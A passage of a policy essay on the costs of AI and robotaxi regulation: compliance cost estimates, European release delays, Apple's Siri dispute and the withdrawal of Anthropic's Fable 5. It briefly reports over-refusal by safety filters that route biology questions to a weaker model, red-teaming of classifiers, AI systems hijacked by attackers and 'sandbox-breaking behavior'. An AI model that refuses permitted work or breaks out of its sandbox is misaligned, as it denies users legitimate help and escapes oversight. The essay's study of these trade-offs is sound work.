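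The nationwide pauses by Cruise and Waymo were the opposite of displacement, because action by the strict state reduced activity in the looser ones. The most likely reason is that each company's cars run the same software everywhere, so a fault found in California is also present in Phoenix. Both companies also had paying customers and a reputation to protect, whereas Uber in 2016 had a week-old pilot and 16 cars that it could move by truck.

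### Did the strict rules backfire?

Critics of strict rules can point out that the one company that left California over the permit later killed someone with a test car in Tempe, Arizona, a state without such checks. California's rule drove out an unusually careless developer, which may have protected Californians while endangering people in Tempe.

However, 20 other companies had accepted the same permit, and the number of permits tripled over the next two years. Uber was already testing in Arizona and might well have expanded there anyway. Its decision to use a single operator came nearly a year after the dispute and applied to its tests generally. The crash is much better evidence that leaving a careless developer unsupervised is dangerous than that California's permit caused the harm.

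California's ban on heavy self-driving vehicles seems to have moved more activity than the permit did. Until April 2026, the state barred self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,001 pounds, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving division, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Texas has plenty of freight, so Aurora may have chosen it regardless of the ban, and this evidence doesn't suggest that Aurora was less careful than the developers who stayed in California. California's new rules allow heavy trucks but require more safety evidence and reporting from every manufacturer, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains.

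Uber and Cruise both failed on safety and left the market, while Waymo grew under California's permits. Supporters of regulation can cite this record, but regulators were only partly responsible for it. Uber gave up its self-driving division almost three years after the crash, during a pandemic that had cut demand for its ordinary rides. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had no comparable scandal but closed in 2022 because its owners stopped funding it. Waymo had better technology and a parent company rich enough to fund years of losses.

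Safety and funding are also hard to separate. Cruise lost more than a year to its suspension while Waymo kept expanding, so the competition that GM cited was partly a result of the crash and of California's response to it. A company that has had a fatal accident might find it harder to raise money even in a state with no rules.

Companies are still sorting themselves between states. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, when Texas required no permit and Tesla had no California permit for driverless cars. If Tesla's safety record turns out to be poor, the case for displacement will look stronger.

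Three companies are too few to settle the question, and the Tempe crash alone is weak statistical evidence. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million test miles by then. One death in that distance is about 30 times the American average of 1.1 per 100 million miles, but the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below the average to more than 150 times it. The NTSB's findings about Uber's management are better evidence of carelessness than the crash. The agency also found no comprehensive study of whether any state's testing rules improved safety.

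An AI company can train and test a model in one state and sell it in all of them, but a robotaxi company has to operate where its passengers are. If Waymo left California, it would lose its passengers in San Francisco. A state rule that covered only testing would therefore be as easy for AI developers to avoid as the permit requirement was for Uber. The New York and Illinois laws are harder to avoid because they cover more than testing.

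## How much do AI safety rules cost developers?

AI safety rules cost developers far more than the $150 permit that Uber turned down. Published estimates range from less than 0.1% to 17% of the cost of building a model, because they cover different duties and kinds of product. For frontier models, estimates for staff time, outside testing and paperwork run from about $200,000 to €1.4 million. Product restrictions and lost selling time can cost far more.

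### Where the 17% and €400,000 figures came from

The two best-known cost estimates for the EU AI Act both come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while drafting the law. The study estimated what five proposed requirements would cost a company with a high-risk AI application, such as software that assesses students, but did not cover frontier models.

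Renda and colleagues estimated compliance costs for a hypothetical "AI unit", a custom system that costs €170,000 to develop. For each requirement, they estimated the staff time needed, valued it at €32 an hour, and added the cost of extra staff, data and outside services. Testing for accuracy and robustness came to €10,733 and human oversight to €7,764. Record-keeping, information for users and checks on training data brought the total to €29,277 a year, or 17.2% of the development cost.

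That percentage applies only to a company that does none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and growing experience to cut the cost by about 36% by 2025, and they assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would count as high-risk. But their figure may be too low, since industry experts told them that €32 an hour was not enough. The total also leaves out certification, which Renda and colleagues estimated would add €16,800 to €23,000.

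The 17% figure spread without these conditions. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* summarised a 2021 report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. CEPS, which led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion probably came from applying the 17% to all AI investment. The arithmetic supports this, since the original study's higher forecast implies EU investment of about €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2% of that is €31 billion. If only a tenth of systems are counted and 36% is then subtracted, the cost falls to about €2 billion.

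The €400,000 figure has a better basis. It is the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for developing and checking products, which the Act requires only for high-risk systems. The original study adds a set-up cost of up to €330,000 to a yearly cost of €71,400, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees, one product and no existing quality system. CEPS objected that Mueller had probably added these two costs together, but the study does the same. The study's numbers came from one expert on medical software at Philips, and six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey found them the most realistic. For a company that only has to upgrade its quality system, the upfront cost is €117,750 to €174,800.

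Mueller and the Commission disagreed about what kind of company is typical. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought it "misleading" to include the cost of a quality system because most companies that make AI systems already have one.

Researchers still repeat both figures without the assumptions behind them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives €400,000 as the most that compliance might cost for "some AI systems and models". *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites a compliance cost of 17% of a system's total expense in arguing that developers should automate compliance. Industry estimates can be higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the initial cost for a 50-person firm with a high-risk product at €320,000 to €600,000, while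 Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000 for the first year.

The 17% figure doesn't scale up to a frontier model. Renda and colleagues assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs, which made it easier to estimate the total for a market of small systems. For a model that cost €457 million to build, the same percentage would be €79 million a year, enough to employ about 1,250 people full-time at the study's wage.

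### Estimates for frontier models

The €457 million is an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which examined general-purpose models directly. The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted stricter rules than negotiators were then considering, so it had a reason to show that compliance was cheap. However, it priced the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version under discussion, and made assumptions that raised the estimate. It used San Francisco salaries, added five evaluation staff to developers' existing teams, and assumed that each model would fail its first outside evaluation and need another.

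The table adds up its estimates for internal evaluation, outside evaluation, documentation and quality management.

| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Compliance cost per model | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

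The investment grows about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the cost of compliance less than doubles. Most of the work is the same for any model, and The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen internal evaluation by only a third.

The percentages look smaller because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counted only the share of the chips' value that each training run used up. On that basis, chips and staff for models such as GPT-4 each cost tens of millions of dollars. If GPT-4 cost €100 million in total, compliance would be about 1% of that. The Future Society's compliance estimate also predates the EU's Code of Practice, whose repeated testing and added safeguards could take more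 staff time than the estimate allowed for.

The most specific estimate for the American state laws comes from *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025). Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each year after that. The bill still required outside audits at the time, so these estimates may be too high for the final law.

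*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports Rinehart's earlier test of the method on a proposed Commerce Department rule that would have made developers of advanced models report to the government every quarter. Claude estimated that compliance would take a company 1,140 hours in the first year, while Grok estimated 380 and ChatGPT 280. The department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. That is 333 hours each if all 15 had to report, but 1,000 each if only five did, so the department's estimate doesn't show which language model came closest.

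Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic", and official ones are not much more reliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. So the RAISE Act figures are best read as a rough guess that the paperwork would keep one or two people busy.

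### Paperwork compared with delay

At an assumed $200 an hour, RAISE Act compliance would cost $214,000 to $562,000 in the first year and $56,000 to $320,000 in each later year. The highest of these figures is 0.6% of the cost of a $100 million training run, which is cheap by current standards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for this year's frontier training programmes, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Even if the language models' estimates were ten times too low, compliance would cost about 1% of a $500 million programme.

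Delaying a release can involve far more money than compliance paperwork. If a model would earn $10 billion a year, releasing it a month late defers about $830 million in revenue. The model would earn $562,000, the highest paperwork estimate, in about half an hour.

The developer may lose less than the full $830 million. If it sells the model for a full year either way, all the revenue arrives a month later, which costs about $83 million at an annual interest rate of 10%. If a newer model will replace this one on a fixed date, the month's sales are lost. But some customers would keep paying for the developer's previous model while they waited. If those payments replaced four-fifths of the month's revenue, the loss would be about $170 million, minus whatever the developer saved by not running the new model.

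Even the $83 million is almost 150 times the highest paperwork estimate, so the number of forms a law requires is a poor guide to its cost if the law also makes a developer wait.

### Testing and security

Counting only the hours spent on compliance documents also leaves out much of the work the documents describe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that people spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break one new safeguard. At $200 an hour, that would cost $340,000, which is within the range for a year of RAISE Act compliance. This figure excludes the cost of the researchers who built the safeguard and the computing power they used.

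Safety work also takes staff away from other projects. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. If those people would otherwise have been improving the model, the move cost Anthropic more than their salaries.

The cost of security is harder to estimate. Renda and colleagues estimated that an information security system for a company with 100 employees would cost €30,000 to set up and €32,550 to audit. Those figures are little help in estimating the cost of protecting a frontier model's weights from a foreign intelligence service.

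### The running cost of safeguards

Developers have published better figures for the filters that block dangerous requests, and a series from Anthropic shows how quickly the cost can fall. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced smaller AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with weapons of mass destruction. Screening added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

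A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. This caught more attacks, including ones that use code words for chemicals, but it took about 50% more compute than the original system. They then cut the compute by a factor of more than 40. In the final design, the first check screens every exchange with very little extra compute by reusing calculations Claude makes while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more compute.

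Anthropic reports that the new system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, reducing the added cost from 23.7% to 1% would lower it from $237 million to $10 million. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A 1% surcharge would add 40 cents to that price, and a 23.7% surcharge would add about $9.50.

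The total burden of safeguards may not keep falling as screening gets cheaper, because more capable models can help with more dangerous tasks. Fable 5 launched with filters that passed some requests to an older, weaker Claude model. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the filters caught almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The company chose to release the model sooner for other users, even though biologists would get a worse product.

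In August, an update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable 5. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic considers the newer safeguards as strong as the old ones, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

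Safety filters can sharply reduce a model's performance on some tasks while barely changing its average score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, which first let an older model answer whatever Fable 5 refused and then counted those refusals as failures. Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took it from second place to 94th. A toxicology lab might therefore need a different model, even though a law firm might never notice the filters.

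### What developers would spend anyway

A law's cost is only the extra spending it causes. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or California's SB 53 applied, so neither law can account for their 23.7% overhead.

Many of the EU's expectations also resemble what large developers already promise. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the Code's safety and security chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, at least five companies' documents contained relevant passages.

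This makes it unlikely that all of the Code's cost is new, but it doesn't show how much of it is. Companies may do less than they describe, or less than the Code specifies. Stelling and colleagues say their comparison does not indicate legal compliance. Five is also a minority of the more than a dozen companies, so most of them may have published nothing on a given measure.

A law that only requires current practice can still become expensive later. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that it would require few changes from most AI companies but would remove a company's incentive to "cut corners or abandon its safety plan" (quoted in Rinehart). Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on safeguards and would drop them next year to match a cheaper rival. A law that requires the safeguards costs the developer nothing this year and $10 million next year. The law also starts to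 improve the product's safety next year, when the developer would otherwise have dropped the safeguards.

### Uncertainty and liability

Critics of AI regulation argue that adding up staff hours misses the larger costs. A UK government evidence report similarly notes that the Commission's study calculated compliance costs but not the effects of uncertainty, higher prices or changes in consumers' trust. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate how much money companies would lose while waiting for certification. They also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which depend heavily on how complicated the rules are.

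Some of the uncertainty comes from late guidance. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that most of about 35 technical standards for the AI Act would not be ready until the end of 2025 or early 2026. Companies can need six to 12 months to implement one standard, and most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026. *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), published by the technology industry association CCIA, presents a legal analysis in which Martin Ebers also predicts legal uncertainty and unjustified costs unless the EU implements the Act better.

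Liability could cost more than any of this. Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that EU fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, even if AI is a small part of its business. That ceiling applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring. The ceiling for breaching duties on general-purpose models is 3%. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, 3% would be $8.5 billion, or about two-thirds of the roughly $13 billion in annual revenue its AI business was on course for.

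A fine for skipping a required test is a penalty, not a cost of compliance. But a careful developer could still be fined despite its best efforts, and that risk depends on how clear its duties are. If Microsoft had a 1% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine this way under the EU's rules, the expected cost would be $85 million a year, far more than any estimate of the paperwork costs. Under California's law, the same 1% chance of a $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $10,000 a year. The liability argument is therefore much stronger against the EU's rules than against the state laws.

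Supporters of regulation reply that the companies covered can afford to comply. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) examines a more demanding policy that would require developers to present a structured argument that a model is safe enough. It notes that frontier development takes so many resources that such a rule would mostly cover companies able to bear the compliance costs and legal uncertainty.

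That is a good reason to doubt that safety rules would bankrupt frontier developers, and the paperwork estimates support it. The rules could still delay deployment, since even a rich company may hold back a model until it knows what they require.

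## Have regulations delayed AI releases?

Regulations have delayed AI releases in Europe, but mostly through privacy law. The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

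### What GovAI counted

GovAI's researchers counted a model as delayed if it was released later in Europe than in the US. They used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each delay or non-release. They call these judgements tentative and acknowledge that a case may have several causes.

The researchers found 68 cases. This total seems to count a model held back from both markets twice, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to roughly 68. They attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. GovAI's summary gives no cause for the other three.

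The percentages count a minor model that arrives a week late the same as a flagship that never arrives. Europeans rarely had to wait for the most capable models. The UK never had to wait for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The EU waited 71 days in spring 2024 for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model. European software developers could build on it from the first day, so the wait mainly affected people who wanted to use Anthropic's own website.

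Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies, which could raise the average substantially. If Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, it would account for about 24 of the 41 EU cases, and the combined EU rate for the other three companies would be 6%.

Delays also became less common over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. Luck could explain part of that. At the average pace of the previous eight years, there would be about 20 releases in five months, and if each had an 11% chance of being late, there would be a 10% chance of seeing no delays. Companies probably release models faster now, which makes luck a less likely explanation. GovAI suggests that delays fell because companies have built up their compliance teams and have more reason to sell widely, and because regulators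 have clarified what privacy law requires.

### Why privacy law caused most of the delays

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, and the UK has kept a similar law since leaving the EU. Developers train models on text and images that inevitably contain personal data, and for years it was unclear what would count as a legal basis for this. GovAI identifies this as the main regulatory barrier. Products that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more trouble than text products. For example, OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025).

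In May 2024, Meta sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they filled in an objection form. It paused this training when Ireland's Data Protection Commission said the plan violated the GDPR, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy. Meta then withheld from Europe a version of its Llama model that could process images, audio and video, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Google had earlier postponed its chatbot Bard after the same regulator raised concerns.

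Some waits were much longer than 71 days. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the US. Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, arrived nine months after the US launch, and at first in only eight EU countries. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe.

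The UK figures help separate the effect of privacy law from that of the EU's other rules. The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms, do not apply in the UK, yet it still had about 26 delays or non-releases. If EU-only laws caused every extra case in the EU, they would have affected about 4% of releases. Even that is probably too high, because GovAI attributes the gap between the EU and the UK to the EU's more aggressive enforcement of privacy law and its slower guidance. The comparison would understate the effect of EU-only laws if companies treated Europe as a single market and held products back from the UK because of EU rules.

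The UK privacy regulator published its expectations for developers of generative AI in October 2026. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, they broadly match the EU's guidance but differ on documentation and especially sensitive data.

GovAI's 11% is therefore a poor forecast of how much safety rules will delay releases. Whether a company may train on Facebook posts has nothing to do with whether its model can help build a weapon. But companies might respond to unclear safety law as they did to unclear privacy law. If delays fell partly because guidance became clearer, that would fit the evidence from medical devices, where approvals were much faster after the FDA issued written guidance.

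### Could companies be blaming regulators unfairly?

A company that runs short of computing power, or hasn't finished the German version of its product, might blame a regulator for the delay. It might also delay a product to put pressure on lawmakers. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect the companies of doing this, while the companies say they are only being careful.

These motives matter because GovAI had to infer causes from public information, and companies control much of what the public knows about their plans. However, regulation would still be the main cause of most cases unless at least 22 of the 56 attributions to it were wrong. The attributions are more convincing where a regulator publicly intervened, as with Bard and Meta's training plan, than where the only evidence is a company's complaint about unpredictable rules. Staying out of Europe to make a political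 point would also be expensive, and CEPA notes that companies later released many of the products they had delayed.

The results are also limited because the dataset covers only four companies, all large American developers with lawyers who specialise in regulation. A start-up might skip Europe without announcing it, or release there without checking the law. The dataset also leaves out Chinese developers and European ones such as Mistral.

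GovAI measures European delays against the US release date, so it can detect rules that make companies treat Europe differently but misses any that slow a release everywhere. If a developer held back a model worldwide for a month to finish tests required by an EU rule, Americans and Europeans would get it on the same day, and GovAI would record no delay.

GovAI also did not measure what Europeans lost by waiting or what the privacy rules protected. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that ten leading developers changed their data protection practices, or promised to, after the UK regulator intervened. The consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb defend the EU's rules, arguing that products should protect users' safety and privacy. Vera Jourová, who led the European Commission's work on the GDPR, accepted that a product might arrive "one,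 two months, half a year later than somewhere else".

Delays can also affect products meant to protect people. A Meta vice president complained that European regulation sometimes slows the launch of "safety and integrity tools", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). John Lidiard, a co-author of the GovAI study, wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules, Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. To do that well, they would need to know how much harm each delay caused.

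### Apple's new Siri

The most prominent delay of 2026 falls outside GovAI's data and involves competition law. On June 8, Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said the assistant would not be available on iPhones or iPads in the EU when their new software came out later that year. EU users would still get it on Macs and Apple's headset. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to Macs as well as phones, so this split supports Apple's claim that the DMA was the obstacle.

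The DMA requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), EU regulators would require the company to let any AI assistant read and send messages, make purchases and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple says this would be dangerous because attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It proposed letting other assistants use the same features safely through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, phased in over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

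The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". He described the 18-month plan as a request for an exemption, during which no other assistant would have an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Both sides seem to be describing the same period, when Siri AI would have had access that its rivals lacked. The Commission objected to this as a head start, although Apple considered it a safe way to introduce a risky feature.

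Apple's security argument is plausible, but the company would also profit from keeping rival assistants at a disadvantage. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the dispute with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In October, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman expected EU users to wait at least about five months, and saw the delay as an attempt to pressure the Commission (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). Apple had also held Siri AI back in China while it worked through local requirements (Lung, *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in EU*).

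There is little evidence on whether the DMA's benefits justify this kind of delay. The Commission's three-year review of the law runs to 83 pages but does not appear to quantify and compare its costs and benefits, according to Markeviciute's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act*. The review does report that some smaller web browsers gained users. One of them, Aloha, reported a 250% increase in new users.

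### Has the AI Act delayed anything?

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release by May 2026. The strongest candidate is the delay of a 2024 OpenAI product, probably Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with ChatGPT. In November 2024, Taylor Wessing listed the AI Act as the law cited for the delay. According to CEPA, the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools created doubt about models that can detect emotion in a speaker's voice. OpenAI later launched Advanced Voice Mode in Europe.

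The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of GovAI's data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU on August 7, 2025, five days after those duties began, and Google released Gemini 3 there in November. But neither company published a meaningful summary of its training data, as the Act requires, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Both gave very brief descriptions, much as they had for earlier models. If Open Future is right, their release dates are weak evidence of how long full compliance would take.

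Companies have had more reason to comply since August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI's researchers had warned that enforcement might create new barriers.

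Since August, no prominent case has emerged of a developer withholding a model from the EU because of the AI Act. This is only weak evidence that the Act causes no delay, because four months is a short time, the Commission may start with informal requests, and a company that postpones a launch to finish an evaluation doesn't have to announce it.

### California's law is harder to study

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but comparing release dates between countries is a poor way to find its effects. A developer that needed more time to comply would probably delay the model across the whole US. Because GovAI uses the US release date as its baseline, that delay would make Europe look faster.

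SB 53 could still delay a release. METR, which evaluates AI models, points out that the law makes the commitments in a company's safety framework legally binding. Suppose a company has promised to finish a test for dangerous biological abilities before every release, and the test is running two weeks late. Before SB 53, the company could have released the model anyway and faced some criticism, but now it must wait or risk a fine.

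To measure that delay, researchers would need to know when the company would have released the model without the law. Internal launch plans might show this, but companies rarely publish them. Similar laws in New York and Illinois do not take effect until 2027, so they could have delayed releases in 2026 only if companies prepared early.

### What the EU postponed

The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule, but the EU gave companies more time to meet other parts of the AI Act. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from July 8, 2026, according to the citation in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026). The law mainly helps companies that make high-risk systems.

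| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into other regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| At least one national "sandbox" for supervised testing in each country | August 2026 | August 2027 |
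| Ban on systems designed to create intimate images without consent | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

The postponed duties include the ones that the 17% and €400,000 cost estimates cover, so nobody can yet observe whether they delay products, except at companies that have started to comply early.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU's amendments changed the dates without fixing the problems, giving everyone "more time to remain uncertain". Companies can show compliance by following official technical standards, but the standards bodies are still writing them. Some products also need approval from an outside body, and few such bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once.

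That criticism is fair if the standards are late again. But if they are ready by December 2027, the extra 16 months will have spared companies from guessing how to comply and then redoing the work. The postponement also leaves people assessed by high-risk systems without the Act's protection for longer.

A separate proposal to make the EU's data rules more workable for AI could matter more for frontier model releases, because privacy law caused most of the measured delays. The European Parliament was still considering it in mid-2026, according to Markeviciute. The EU was also reviewing its copyright rules, and stricter rules could cause new delays.

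### Models that nobody releases to the public

GovAI's finding of no delays in early 2026 covers only public releases. It therefore leaves out waits for models that developers offered only to organisations they had chosen, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners. ENISA had to wait for one of the most powerful models even though it is responsible for defending against the attacks such models make easier.

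GovAI concludes that US national security concerns, which led to the export controls on Anthropic's models, may now limit European access more than regulation does.

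## Where do users go when a leading model is withdrawn?

Many users seem to stay with the same developer if they can. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Italians searched for ways around the block. After Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June 2026, its traffic on one large marketplace fell by only about 5%, although a cheap Chinese rival was growing quickly. Both withdrawals happened almost overnight, so researchers can compare users' behavior just before and after. Neither resulted from an AI safety law, since Italy acted on privacy grounds and the United States on national security grounds.

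### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train it. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and Italians got the service back in late April.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's block to study how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. They compared about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, using time-stamped records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Under this design, called "difference-in-differences", the block was the likely cause if Italians' output changed after it and their neighbours' did not.

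On the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to publish a finished version of their software. Publishing a version is rare, so the daily chance fell by only about 1.2 percentage points, from roughly 2.4%. The drop disappeared over the next three working days. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

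The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and finds no significant overall change in Italians' output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced programmers fixed fewer reported problems, but their total output held steady. Less experienced programmers may have done better without ChatGPT because its wrong answers took them a long time to correct, or because it distracted them. The study's measure of experience is crude, since it counts anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced.

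Both versions report the same rise in attempts to get around the block. On April 3, the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index. They averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by nearly 10%, while use of ordinary Tor connections, which firewalls can detect more easily, hardly changed.

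The search figures show that people looked for a way around the block, but not how many found one. People also use Tor for many things besides ChatGPT. Many employers forbid tools like Tor, so most of the evasion probably happened on private devices. The block did not cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, so programmers could keep using it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's results suggest that people can evade a national block within days. They do not suggest that the block sent anyone to a less careful developer, because the study did not measure the use of rival chatbots. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was still using OpenAI's product, but without the Italian regulator's protection.

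### Fable 5 goes offline

The American withdrawal came ten days after the government set up a voluntary system for examining new models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The public might wait longer, because the 30 days cover only the time before those partners get the model. The section of the order that creates this system states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

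On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

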